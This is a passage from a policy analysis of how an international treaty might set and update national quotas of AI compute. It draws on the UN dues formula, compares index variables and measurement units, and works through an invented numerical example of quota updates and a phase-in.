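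Breaking a compute quota can also do more damage than failing to pay UN dues. A member that pays nothing withholds only its own share of the budget, which the ceiling limits to 22 per cent. A quota sets no similar limit on how far a state can exceed it. If a state entitled to 4.4 million chips installed twice as many, the world total would be 22 per cent above the cap even if every other state complied, and the state could install three or four times its quota.

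Timing matters for the same reason. Article 19 tolerates about two years of unpaid dues. If the compute used to train leading AI systems went on doubling every six months, it would grow sixteenfold in that time:

2⁴ = 16

A compute treaty would need a way to discover a breach and a response to it within weeks or months. The UN knows exactly how much each member has paid and when, because the money arrives in its own accounts, but a treaty body would not automatically learn that a government had filled an unregistered data centre.

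Sharing compute would be easier in one respect, because a treaty would hardly need an exception for hardship. Some UN members fall behind on their dues because they are poor, at war or cut off from banks, and the General Assembly has to judge their excuses. Cuba, for example, blamed the American embargo for its unpaid dues in 2025. Poverty would not cause a country to exceed a compute quota.

### What carries over

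The UN's numbers are of little use for compute, and its enforcement is an example of what to avoid. Its separation of the formula from the data is more useful, because it can apply whether states want large shares or small ones. At each update, a government can challenge the formula or a statistic, but it has no accepted way to ask for a better percentage. A compute treaty could copy this separation if the large holders of compute accepted the first formula. Their acceptance matters because they could walk away from the formula more easily than Michigan could.

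The Committee on Contributions is also worth copying, because it gives negotiators a shared set of figures and tells them what each change would cost their states. Experts could do the same for compute quotas, but they would need more power to check the data. The Committee relies mainly on figures that governments supply and has no inspectors, which is tolerable when few states would gain much from cheating.

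It cannot make anyone pay, either. In NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Financing the United Nations* (2026), Thibault Camelli and Ronny Patz list payment discipline and Article 19 among the problems that only member states can deal with. The Committee does advise the Assembly on which states in arrears should keep their votes. A compute treaty would do better to give such judgements to a separate body, because a state accused of exceeding its quota would otherwise have a reason to discredit the people who calculated it.

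## What could compute quotas be tied to, and can it be measured?

A treaty that updated compute quotas by formula would need an index variable, the statistic that each quota is tied to. States would want a variable that a neutral body publishes regularly and that no government can raise just to get a larger quota. No published treaty proposal specifies one, so the table compares five candidates based on how the statistics work.

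| Index variable | Who would gain most, compared with today | Who produces the figures, and how often | How a state could raise its own figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| National income | Rich countries with little compute, such as Japan and Germany | National statistical offices, yearly; usable after about two years | Overstate output or keep its currency strong |
| Population | India and other populous, poorer countries | UN Population Division, every two or three years, from censuses often ten years apart | Overcount residents or claim disputed territory |
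| Installed AI compute | The United States, which would keep its lead | China's government, quarterly; private researchers elsewhere | Buy chips |
| Electricity supply | China | Grid operators and energy ministries, monthly or yearly | Build power stations |
| Weighted mix | Depends on the weights | All of the above, at the pace of the slowest | Any of the above, or bargain over the weights |

### Who has the world's AI compute

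Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in October 2026 that the United States had acquired 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 and China about 10 per cent, including chips China makes itself. The estimate relies mainly on customs records. This works because companies package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). The American share of new compute was higher in the first half of 2026, at 78 per cent.

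Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so chips bought since then make up nearly all of today's stock. The 72 per cent is therefore a fair guide to the United States' current share. The next table compares it with shares calculated on other bases, in per cent. The income shares come from the current UN scale, and the population and electricity shares are rounded from recent international statistics.

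| | AI compute | World income | World population | World electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72 | 25 | 4 | 14 |
| China | 10 | 18 | 17 | 33 |
| All other countries | 18 | 57 | 79 | 53 |

Under a cap of 20 million chips, the United States would get 14.4 million if quotas were proportional to present compute, 5 million if they were proportional to national income, and about 800,000 if they were proportional to population.

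The choice of variable therefore matters far more than any later update. China's share of world income rose by about 1.8 percentage points between the last two UN scales, a large change for national accounts. Allocating compute quotas by income instead of present holdings would immediately cut the United States' share by 47 percentage points. American negotiators would be unlikely to accept that loss just because a formula produced it, but keeping the present division permanently would probably be unacceptable to other governments.

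A treaty could get around this by indexing the change in each quota rather than its level. States would bargain over the first division, and afterwards each quota would rise or fall in proportion to the state's share of the index variable. Suppose they began with today's compute shares and the American share of world income then fell from 25 to 24 per cent:

United States: 72 × 24/25 = 69.1

All others: 28 × 76/75 = 28.4

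New American quota: 69.1 / (69.1 + 28.4) = 70.9 per cent

Indexation would update states' shares smoothly, but the result would still depend almost entirely on their starting shares. The UN formula avoids this problem by calculating every rate from scratch based on capacity to pay, but no comparable principle exists for compute.

### Income, population and electricity

National income is the easiest variable to adopt, since the UN already collects it for all 193 members. The data are two years old, but this does little harm because income shares change by only a few per cent a year. Data on installed compute would be too old to use after the same delay, because at 3.3-fold growth a year, about nine-tenths of the chips in use would be newer than the figures.

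Exchange rates are a bigger problem. If a country had a million chips and its currency permanently lost a quarter of its value, its quota would eventually shrink by about a quarter. It would then have to switch off some 250,000 working chips, even though nothing had changed in its data centres. Under the UN scale, a weaker currency at least reduces the contribution a country has to pay.

Population is harder to manipulate through economic policy, and giving every person an equal claim has obvious moral appeal. But dividing 20 million chips among 8.2 billion people gives one chip for every 410 people, so a country that overcounted its population by a million would gain about 2,400 chips every year at almost no cost. Population is also a poor measure of a country's ability to use the chips, so a population index would probably work only if states could sell or lease their unused allowances.

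Electricity supply is closer to what a data centre needs. It is also metered, so it is harder to dispute than an exchange rate. China would gain most, because it produces about a third of the world's electricity. Hydropower exporters and countries with aluminium smelters would also gain, for reasons unrelated to AI.

States could build power stations to earn quota, but the reward would be tiny. The world generates about 31,000 terawatt-hours a year, and a one-gigawatt plant running without a break produces 8.76:

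20,000,000 × 8.76 / 31,000 = about 5,700 chips

The same plant could power roughly a million chips, so no government would build it for the quota.

A treaty could count only data centres' electricity use, but this would include much ordinary computing. Chinese computing facilities consumed 170 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, about 1.6 per cent of the country's electricity, according to *算力设施领域节能降碳工作不断推进* (2026). That is an average of 19 gigawatts. China's AI chips are equivalent to perhaps 2 million H100s, which would draw about 2 gigawatts at a kilowatt each. Even if Chinese chips are less efficient, most of the electricity must go to other servers and cooling.

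### Installed compute and the reward for building

Large holders would find installed compute the easiest basis for quotas to accept, because it would let them keep what they have. The main problem is that a country could raise its quota by building more.

Suppose governments agree to cap the world's stock at 20 million chips and to divide it by the shares that inspectors find a year later. One country has 2 million of the 20 million chips in existence. If it buys another million before the count and nobody else builds, its share becomes

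3 / 21 = 14.3 per cent

and its quota is 2.86 million instead of 2 million. Other governments can do the same sum. If they also expand by half, the country's share is

3 / 30 = 10 per cent

which is where it began. The world would then have 30 million chips under a cap of 20 million, and owners would have to switch off 10 million that they had just bought. An agreement meant to slow the growth of compute would have speeded it up.

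The incentive changes once the cap is in force, because a state that obeys it can't build beyond its quota. It can still lose quota by building too little. If the country with 2 million permitted chips installed only 1 million while all the others filled their quotas, it would have

1 / 19 = 5.3 per cent

of the stock at the next update, and its quota would fall by almost half. A government that delayed a data centre to protect its power grid, or closed one after an accident, would pay for it permanently. A state that cheated would gain, unless the treaty left chips above the quota out of the count.

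China's official target shows how such a rule could change national plans. TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026) reports that the government wants 9,800 EFLOPS of AI compute by 2030, where one EFLOPS is 10¹⁸ operations per second. *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (周 and 赵, 2026) puts China's capacity at 2,592 EFLOPS at the end of September 2026, 146 per cent more than a year before. Reaching the target by the end of 2030 would take growth of only about 37 per cent a year. If quotas were going to follow installed capacity while the rest of the world's stock more than tripled every year, the government would have a strong reason to raise the target.

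Governments can influence their rivals' figures as well. Export controls help explain why China has so little compute for the size of its economy. If quotas were tied to installed compute, each export licence that Washington refused would lower China's future quota and raise everyone else's. China would be unlikely to sign such a treaty without some limit on export controls.

#### A fixed year or an outside variable

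Basing quotas on a fixed reference year removes the incentive to build more compute for a larger quota, provided the year is already over when negotiators first discuss it. If they announce a future date, companies will rush to install chips before it. But a fixed year can't keep quotas current, and it would turn that year's data errors into permanent rights. The records for past years also have large gaps. Epoch AI warns that its ownership data have weaker coverage before 2023.

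Tying quotas to something other than compute, such as income or population, keeps them current without rewarding countries for building data centres. Income is not completely independent of compute, which may help an economy grow, but this would raise a country's next quota much less than buying chips would if quotas were tied to installed compute. The drawback is that some countries would have quotas they couldn't fill, while others would have data centres they couldn't use because their quotas were too small.

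States could combine the two methods by basing the initial quotas on each country's compute in a past year and updating them according to changes in income. No country would then gain quota by building more compute or lose it by waiting to build. Countries that started late would have the strongest objection, since the early lead of the United States would shrink only as fast as its share of the world economy.

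### A weighted mix

A mix would let negotiators split the difference between these principles. If income counted for half, and population and installed compute for a quarter each, the shares would be

United States: 0.5 × 25 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.25 × 72 = 31.5 per cent

China: 0.5 × 18 + 0.25 × 17 + 0.25 × 10 = 15.75 per cent

All others: 0.5 × 57 + 0.25 × 79 + 0.25 × 18 = 52.75 per cent

A mix also weakens, but does not remove, the incentive to build compute to gain quota. In the example above, an extra million chips added 860,000 to the quota. If installed compute had a weight of a quarter, they would add about 215,000.

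The drawback of a weighted mix is that countries can easily bargain over the weights. Moving ten points of weight from installed compute to population would cut the United States' quota by 6.8 percentage points of the world total, or 1.36 million chips, and no statistic shows which weight is right. Since 2008, the International Monetary Fund has used a weighted mix to guide how it divides quotas among its members, who still negotiate the actual quotas. Half the weight is on output and the rest is on openness to trade, economic variability and reserves.

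### One unit for different chips

Any formula that includes installed compute needs a way to add up chips with very different computing power. China's share of the world total, for example, depends heavily on the unit used.

| What the estimate counts | China's share (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Number of AI chips | About 18 |
| Performance of large AI clusters, May 2025 | 15 |
| Power capacity in gigawatts | About 11 |
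| Performance of AI chips acquired since 2022 | About 10 |
| Chips that ownership data attribute to China | 5.5 |

The chip count comes from 何, the cluster figure from Epoch AI, and the gigawatt figure from Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*. The lowest share comes from Koopmanschap and Barten, who report 1.12 million of 20.2 million chips. The estimates differ in date and coverage as well as in unit. Still, under a cap of 20 million chips, a treaty that didn't specify what to count could leave China with anywhere from 1.1 to 3.6 million.

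China has the most developed national system for such counting. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) describes how the industry ministry converts the capacity of all processors to their theoretical peak in FP32, a format that uses 32 bits for each number. Operators report every quarter, officials visit at least a tenth of machine rooms at random, and provincial authorities check electricity and data-traffic meters. Operators must also register every computing centre with more than 100 standard racks of 2.5 kilowatts, according to *上海市经济信息化委关于开展 2024 年本市算力资源摸底工作的通知* (2025), a notice from Shanghai's economy and information technology commission (上海市经济和信息化委员会). That threshold is 250 kilowatts, enough for about 250 H100s.

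The published totals for AI compute can't be in FP32, however. An H100 can perform 989 × 10¹² operations per second in FP16, a less precise format common in AI, but only 67 × 10¹² in FP32. The September figure would therefore correspond to

2,592 × 10¹⁸ / (989 × 10¹²) = 2.6 million H100s, if it is in FP16

2,592 × 10¹⁸ / (67 × 10¹²) = 38.7 million H100s, if it is in FP32

The second number is about twice the world's stock. *电子信息制造业新产品、新模式、新场景不断涌现* (2026) shows that the ministry did specify FP16 when it gave a figure of 1,882 EFLOPS for March 2026. If a treaty left out the number format, its figures could be misread by a factor of fifteen.

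The Chinese statistics look plausible if they are read as FP16. CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) gives an official total for the end of 2025 that equals about 1.6 million H100s. Epoch AI's work on smuggling implies about 2 million for the same date. The official figure is only about a fifth lower, although the two methods share almost no data.

#### What a peak figure hides

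A chip's peak performance depends only on how fast it can do arithmetic, but AI work also requires moving data in and out of memory. The H20, which Nvidia designed for sale in China under American export limits, has an FP16 peak of 148 × 10¹² operations per second, 15 per cent of the H100's. Yet its memory is faster, transferring 4,000 gigabytes per second against the H100's 3,350.

Li and colleagues describe an alternative unit from Kohlenberg's *A Compute Commodity Clearinghouse* that gives weight to both. It adds half the peak in trillions of operations, a tenth of the host processor's speed, a fifth of the memory size in gigabytes and a fifth of the memory speed. An H100 scores

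0.5 × 989 + 0.1 × 120 + 0.2 × 80 + 0.2 × 3,350 = 1,192.5

With the same host processor, and ignoring a correction for memory design, an H20 with its 96 gigabytes would score

0.5 × 148 + 0.1 × 120 + 0.2 × 96 + 0.2 × 4,000 = 905

or 76 per cent of an H100. The same chip would use up five times as much quota under this unit as under a count of peak performance. Neither figure is wrong, because the H20 is slow at training large models and quite good at running them for users.

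Commercial markets haven't settled on a unit either. Li and colleagues found at least five different meanings of "standard compute unit" in AI computing. In May 2026, the exchange operator CME and the data company Silicon Data announced one of these for futures contracts. It defines a unit as one H100 running in FP16 for an hour.

The Chinese totals also don't show whether chips are in use or close enough together to train one model. The authorities do collect some of this information. A 2025 survey asked companies for chip numbers, the proportion of Chinese-made chips and the share of racks in use (上海市经济和信息化委员会, 2025). Companies were responsible for the accuracy of their figures and normally couldn't change them later. But officials with a national target to meet have some reason to prefer high totals, and an international quota would give them another.

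### Peak capacity, usable capacity and operations performed

Peak capacity is the number of operations the chips could perform if every circuit worked all the time. Usable capacity is smaller, because some chips are broken, too hot or badly connected. The number of operations performed is smaller still, because chips are idle when data hasn't reached them or no customer is using them.

Li and colleagues cite six months of records from 155,410 AI chips in Alibaba's data centres, which show that the company could assign only 68 per cent of them to jobs. Some of the rest lacked a free host processor or were in the wrong part of the network, and Alibaba kept others in reserve. New scheduling software raised the figure to 93 per cent. The same chips then provided 37 per cent more usable compute, but a quota on chips would not have changed.

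A cluster of 1,000 H100s shows what the difference could mean for a treaty. Over a year, its peak output is about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the operator assigns 68 per cent of the chips and they run at 40 per cent of their peak, a typical rate for training, the cluster performs

3.1 × 10²⁵ × 0.68 × 0.4 = 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

By peak output, it could exceed a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP three times over. By operations performed, it would stay below.

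Hardware and software improvements can widen the gap further. According to Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A cap on peak performance would not have accounted for this difference.

Li and colleagues conclude that peak figures are not enough and that operators should meter what their machines deliver. They work for a company that promotes its own unit for this. Their measured ratings for some chips differ greatly from what the data sheets imply, and the difference is 74 per cent for AMD's MI300X. Outsiders can't reproduce the measured values from public specifications, which would be a serious weakness in an international formula. Peak capacity is crude, but an inspector can check it by counting chips and reading a data sheet. It is the better measure for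 dividing quotas, while a rule against dangerous training runs would have to be based on operations.

### Chips rented abroad

Suppose an American company owns 100,000 chips in Malaysia and rents them to a Chinese developer. The chips are Malaysian by location, American by ownership and Chinese by use. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that customers can use many AI supercomputers remotely through cloud services, so a machine's location doesn't show who uses it.

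Chip ownership is also a poor guide to who uses the compute. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes separate estimates of the compute that developers use.

National accounts offer a precedent for counting compute by either location or ownership, since gross domestic product measures production within a country's territory and gross national income measures what its residents earn. A treaty could use either method, as long as every state used the same one. If Malaysia counted chips by location and the United States counted them by ownership, 100,000 American-owned chips in Malaysia would appear in both countries' totals.

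The location of data centres is probably the best basis for a quota. The host government can inspect a data centre and cut its power, and foreign inspectors can visit it. But a country could then use far more compute than its quota by renting abroad, and small countries could sell access to their allowances, much as some now register other countries' ships. Counting compute by the user's country would prevent this, but it would depend on cloud companies knowing who their customers are. A treaty could base quotas on location and require companies to report large foreign customers separately.

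### What meters and inspectors could supply

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 technical methods for monitoring and controlling AI chips. The table covers those that could provide figures for a quota formula.

| Method | What it could measure | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Chip types and hours used, by customer | Usable now, but only within each cloud company |
| Power meters at a site | Approximate capacity | Usable now for rough estimates |
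| Identity checks on cloud customers | Who rents the chips | Near term |
| Software that classifies workloads | Whether a site is training AI | Usable now with a cooperative operator; near term against evasion |
| Meters on the chips | Operations performed | Needs research and development |

Classifiers identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody had systematically tested them against operators who disguised their work. Similarly, no published study gives the rate of false alarms for power readings.

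Only meters on the chips could count operations directly. One design would put 10,000 small security blocks on each chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of an H100's 80 billion, so there is enough space for them. The H100 already has counters for operations and power use, but its designers meant them for finding faults, and the owner can access them through the chip's control software.

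Ansari cites estimates that development would take 18 months to four years and that the chips would take another four years to spread widely. If work began now, meters would cover most of the stock between the middle of 2032 and the end of 2034. A fixed cap could delay this further. Old chips soon become a small part of a stock that triples every year, but under a cap owners would replace them more slowly.

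Finding chips is more urgent for a first count. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to an owner, but identified the buildings housing only about 15 per cent of them. Satellites reliably detect sites above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, while the Chinese register covers centres a fortieth of that size.

Smuggling makes the count less certain. An estimated 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of the country's compute. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world total at 17.1 million. Holding its legal compute constant, China could have about 9 to 17 per cent of that total. Trade statistics also conflict, with China recording $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025 and Malaysia recording only $0.6 billion of exports to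 China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*.

Many American policymakers now want chips to have a way of verifying their location, which CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* calls location verification. This could help assign chips to countries, but it would not count the operations they perform. Tracking new chips from the factory would be more reliable than searching for them later. TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, so inspectors could record most of the supply in a few places. Chinese factories would need separate inspections, but their output is small for now. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

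### Who could play the part of the UN Statistics Division

The UN Statistics Division could already supply income and population figures for a compute formula. It could also send governments a questionnaire on chips, but most would have no official figure to report. China is an exception. Its industry ministry announced in September 2026 that it now monitors computing power nationwide (China Daily, *Nation's smart computing scale surges*, 2026).

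Epoch AI comes closest to measuring compute worldwide. It publishes its data and methods, updates them several times a year and covers countries that report nothing. But it estimates its figures from company disclosures, customs records and analysts' reports, and it has no right to enter data centres. A government facing the loss of a million chips would not accept a private research group's estimate, however careful. Such a group would be more useful as an outside check on official figures.

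Ansari describes proposals for an international AI agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Such an agency could collect national declarations and check them against factory records, power meter readings and site visits. It could start with companies rather than countries, since the records of five American firms would cover about 70% of the world's compute. China would want its own inspectors present, and the United States would want the same access to Chinese sites.

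If the agency used the same declaration to set quotas and check compliance, states would have less to gain from lying. A state that exaggerated its chips to win a larger quota would risk appearing to exceed its current one, and a state that hid chips would get a smaller quota at the next update. This works only if the formula includes installed compute. If quotas depended on income alone, a state could hide chips without reducing its next quota, and it would gain nothing by exaggerating.

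The agency would also need a rule for governments that don't return its questionnaire. The UN Statistics Division fills such gaps with its best estimate. Where quotas depend on installed compute, the agency could instead count only the chips it can trace to a country, which would give governments a reason to reply. Under this rule, China would have been credited with 1.12 million chips rather than about 2 million.

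## What would an indexed compute quota look like over two updates?

Suppose a treaty divides a capped stock of AI chips according to national income and gives poorer countries something extra. No government has proposed such a formula, and the five groups used here are invented, with round numbers. A, B, C and D each count as a single party and loosely resemble the United States, China, Europe and India, respectively. E contains the many remaining states, none of them large enough to come near a ceiling.

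| Group | Income ($ trillion) | Population (million) | Income per person | Share of world income (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 350 | $85,714 | 30 |
| B | 20 | 1,400 | $14,286 | 20 |
| C | 25 | 750 | $33,333 | 25 |
| D | 5 | 1,450 | $3,448 | 5 |
| E | 20 | 4,050 | $4,938 | 20 |
| World | 100 | 8,000 | $12,500 | 100 |

The formula uses the UN scale's low-income adjustment, with its 80 per cent gradient, and its 22 per cent ceiling. It leaves out the debt adjustment, the floor and the averaging over several years, which would lengthen the arithmetic without changing the argument. It reverses the low-income adjustment because states want a large quota but a small UN bill. Groups below the world average income per person get a bonus, which comes out of the shares of groups above it.

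### The first quotas

D and E are below the world average of $12,500 per person, so the formula multiplies their income shares by 1 + 0.8(T − y)/T, where T is the world average and y is the group's own income per person:

D: 5 × [1 + 0.8 × (12,500 − 3,448)/12,500] = 5 × 1.579 = 7.90

E: 20 × [1 + 0.8 × (12,500 − 4,938)/12,500] = 20 × 1.484 = 29.68

The two bonuses come to 2.90 + 9.68 = 12.58 points. A, B and C have 75 points between them and pay in proportion to their shares, so each keeps the same fraction:

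(75 − 12.58)/75 = 0.8323

A: 30 × 0.8323 = 24.97

B: 20 × 0.8323 = 16.65

C: 25 × 0.8323 = 20.81

A is now 2.97 points over the ceiling. The formula cuts it to 22 and spreads the excess over the other four, whose combined share rises from 75.03 to 78:

78/75.03 = 1.0396

B: 16.65 × 1.0396 = 17.3

C: 20.81 × 1.0396 = 21.6

D: 7.90 × 1.0396 = 8.2

E: 29.68 × 1.0396 = 30.9

C ends up just under the ceiling. If it had gone over, the formula would have capped it as well and spread its excess over B, D and E.

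The UN exempts the state at the ceiling from funding low-income relief, but in this example A contributes to it along with B and C. If the treaty exempted A, B's quota would be 16.1 per cent and C's 20.1 per cent, and D and E would gain what B and C lost. A would get 22 per cent either way. Even a rule about the order of steps can therefore move more than a percentage point from one party to another.

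### Two updates

Three years later, the incomes of A to E have risen to 33, 26, 26, 7 and 23 trillion dollars, and populations have not changed. World income is $115 trillion, or $14,375 per person. The income shares are now 28.696, 22.609, 22.609, 6.09 and 20 per cent.

D: 6.09 × [1 + 0.8 × (14,375 − 4,828)/14,375] = 6.09 × 1.531 = 9.32

E: 20 × 1.484 = 29.68

Bonuses: 3.23 + 9.68 = 12.91 points

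Fraction that A, B and C keep: (73.91 − 12.91)/73.91 = 0.8253

A: 28.696 × 0.8253 = 23.68

B and C: 22.609 × 0.8253 = 18.66 each

The ceiling takes 1.68 points from A, and the others' shares rise by a factor of 78/76.32 = 1.0220:

B and C: 18.66 × 1.0220 = 19.1 each

D: 9.32 × 1.0220 = 9.5

E: 29.68 × 1.0220 = 30.3

For the second update, suppose each group's income grows at the same rate as before, to 36.3, 33.8, 27.04, 9.8 and 26.45 trillion dollars. The same steps leave A, B and C with a fraction of 0.8195, and the ceiling then raises the other groups' shares by a factor of 1.0039.

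| Group | Income growth between updates | First quota (per cent) | After the first update | After the second update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 22.0 | 22.0 | 22.0 |
| B | 30% | 17.3 | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| C | 4% | 21.6 | 19.1 | 16.7 |
| D | 40% | 8.2 | 9.5 | 10.9 |
| E | 15% | 30.9 | 30.3 | 29.6 |

C's share falls from 21.63 to 19.07 per cent at the first update, although its income grew by a trillion dollars. That was growth of 4 per cent, while world income grew by 15 per cent. The UN Committee on Contributions has noted that a state's share in the UN scale can also fall even if its income has grown.

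E's quota fell by half a point at the first update, even though its income had grown exactly as fast as the world's and its income share and bonus had therefore stayed the same. A, the richest country, had declined slightly relative to the others. It was less far above the ceiling than before, so the formula had less of its excess to redistribute. E's diplomats would have trouble explaining at home why E lost chips as a result.

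A's quota stays at the 22 per cent ceiling for six years, even though its share of world income falls from 30 to 27.2 per cent, because without the ceiling the formula would still give it at least 22 per cent. After one more update at these growth rates, A would drop below the ceiling and B would reach it.

#### A larger quota for a smaller income

Reversing the UN adjustment also reverses the jump at the income threshold. A state just below the world average contributes nothing to the bonuses, while a state just above it gives up about a sixth of its share. In the first calculation, B is 14 per cent above the average. If its income had been $16.9 trillion instead of $20 trillion, it would have been slightly below the average, and its quota would have been 17.9 per cent instead of 17.3. Under a cap of 20 million chips, B would have gained almost 130,000 chips, and C's quota would have fallen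 by more than a percentage point.

Near the threshold, B would want to understate its income, although the usual worry about an income index is that governments will overstate theirs to win quota. A weaker currency would also lower the figure, without false accounting, because the formula counts income in dollars.

The treaty could remove the jump by giving the bonuses first and then scaling all shares down so that they total 100 per cent. The scaling would reduce D's and E's shares too, and D's first quota would be 7.7 per cent instead of 8.2. Alternatively, the treaty could require the largest powers to give up quota for the bonuses whatever their income per person. A 1997 draft in UN records contained a related exception that barred permanent members of the Security Council from receiving low-income relief. The present UN formula has no such rule.

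### A fixed total and a growing one

Whether C's lost share matters depends on the total cap. If the cap stays at 20 million chips, C's quota falls from 4.33 million to 3.81 million at the first update, and it has to switch off 512,000 working chips. At the second update it has to switch off another 479,000. If the cap grows by 20 per cent to 24 million at the first update, C's quota rises to 4.58 million, so it can add 250,000 chips even though its share falls.

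In general, a party keeps its absolute quota as long as the total grows by at least the ratio of its old share to its new one:

21.63/19.07 = 1.134

So C is safe at the first update if the cap has grown by at least 13.4 per cent, or a little over 4 per cent a year. At the second update its share falls slightly faster, and the cap would have to grow by another 14.3 per cent to keep C safe.

| Total cap | C's first quota | After the first update | After the second update |
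|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 20 million chips | 4.33 million | 3.81 million | 3.34 million |
| Grows by 20 per cent at each update | 4.33 million | 4.58 million | 4.80 million |
| Doubles every year | 4.33 million | 30.5 million | 213 million |

The last row is more realistic than it looks. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), in their write-up of Luisa Rodriguez's interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, describe a world in which countries use a cap on compute to hold growth to one doubling a year. His team's scenario, Plan A, lets the production of robots and compute grow fourfold each year. According to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a sympathetic commentary, the American cap alone reaches 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032. With totals rising that fast, no country would have to switch off compute because of an update, and a loss of two or three points would cause complaints rather than a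 crisis. Congress eased reapportionment in the same way, by repeatedly enlarging the House.

But governments would sign a cap because they wanted less compute than the market would build. Europe 2031 forecasts that growth in the world's AI compute will slow from about 2.2-fold a year to 1.25-fold by 2031. Even at that slower pace, the stock would grow more in one year than the 20 per cent cap allows in three. Each update becomes more painful as the cap tightens, and if the cap halts growth, one country's quota can rise only if another's falls.

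A generous total is also risky. Kokotajlo points out that if an agreement breaks down after compute has accumulated for some years, the race that follows will be faster, because everyone will have ten or even a hundred times as much of it. He proposes making the growth reversible by arranging for the data centres built after the deal to be destroyed if it collapses. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause the development of more capable AI while their compute keeps doubling every six months. A follower that secretly resumed development would need 12 months to catch the leader at the start of the pause, but only 5.74 months two years later. In the model's main example, the monitoring needed to deter cheating becomes too expensive after 18.9 months for the pause to remain worthwhile to both sides. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months.

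Gan offers these numbers as an illustration, not as estimates, but their direction is plausible. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a sixteenfold increase over two years makes research four times as fast at a given level of AI capability. A 20 per cent increase over three years would speed it up by less than 10 per cent. Raising the total quickly to spare C an embarrassment would therefore leave negotiators less time to respond to a cheat.

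Another, simpler temptation is to set the total too high at the start so that nobody has to cut. The European Union did this with carbon permits in 2005. Their price crashed, and regulators later tightened the cap. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) counts the scheme as a success because the emissions it covers have fallen by roughly 47 per cent. Regulators had time to correct that mistake, but if a compute cap is meant to prevent a particular dangerous system, a few years of excess quota might be enough for somebody to build it.

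Trading allowances could spare C from switching off chips without raising the total. After the first update, D is allowed to use 1.9 million chips but might have the power and buildings for far fewer, so C could lease half a million allowances from it. Plan A already has a permit market, but it determines which companies get permits, not how large each country's total should be. In the passage that *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) quotes, countries first agree to cap their production, and companies then bid for permits to build and trade them freely.

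### Updating every year

With an update every three years, C's share falls by 2.6 points at once. If updates were annual and incomes grew steadily, the share would fall from 21.6 per cent to 20.8, 19.9 and then 19.1 per cent. Under a level cap, C would then have to switch off roughly 170,000 chips a year, which it could do mostly by not replacing old ones.

B has an even better reason to want yearly updates. By the end of the second year, its income entitles it to 18.5 per cent, but under a three-year table its quota is still 17.3 per cent. B would see the difference of 235,000 chips as chips it had earned but could not use. For a rising power that already suspects the treaty of protecting the leader, yearly updates ease this dispute more than any other.

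The new disputes would be about data. Suppose the formula uses a single year's income and C's currency loses a tenth of its value in that year. C's quota would fall to 20.0 per cent, and it would lose about 319,000 chips, almost twice as many as in a normal year. If the currency recovered, C would get them back twelve months later, having idled them unnecessarily. Averaging income over several years, as the UN does, would reduce this problem. Updating less often would not, because a three-year table based on the same bad year would make the loss last three years.

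Companies would also want to know their country's quota for more than a year ahead before they commit to a data centre. Three yearly updates would give three chances to contest a statistic, and at the UN each extra update would also mean another vote. A treaty could avoid those votes by letting the new table take effect by default, so yearly updates make most sense with a strict rule on overrides.

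### Moving from present holdings to the formula

The least realistic part of the example is that its first quotas apply the formula in full from the first day. Suppose A now has 72 per cent of the world's chips, B has 10, C has 9, D has 2 and E has 7. The figures for A and B follow current estimates for the United States and China, and the other three are guesses. A would not sign, because it would have to go from 14.4 million chips to 4.4 million overnight.

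A phase-in rule mixes the two divisions and shifts the weight over time:

quota = (1 − w) × share of present holdings + w × share under the formula

Let w be zero at signing, one third at the first update, two thirds at the second, and one at the third, which comes nine years after signing.

| Group | At signing (per cent) | After the first update | After the second update |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 | 55.3 | 38.7 |
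| B | 10 | 13.0 | 17.2 |
| C | 9 | 12.4 | 14.1 |
| D | 2 | 4.5 | 7.9 |
| E | 7 | 14.8 | 22.1 |

C's grievance disappears for the period this table covers because its quota keeps rising. Its share under the formula is falling, but its quota started far below that share. For six years, the phase-in replaces a dispute among all the parties with a transfer from A to the other four.

A can be spared from switching off chips only if the total grows. For 22 per cent to equal A's original 14.4 million chips in the ninth year, the cap would have to reach

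14.4/0.22 = 65.5 million

That is 3.3 times the original cap, or growth of about 14 per cent a year. Europe 2031 gives the present growth of the world's compute as about 2.2-fold a year, which would produce the same increase in a year and a half. If the cap rose by the same proportion at each update, A's quota would reach 16.4 million chips at the first and 17.1 million at the second, then return to 14.4 million at the third, so A would have to give up the chips it had added. It would end the nine years with as many chips as it had at the start, while the others went from 5.6 million to 51 million. Whether an American government would accept that depends on how much it feared the alternative.

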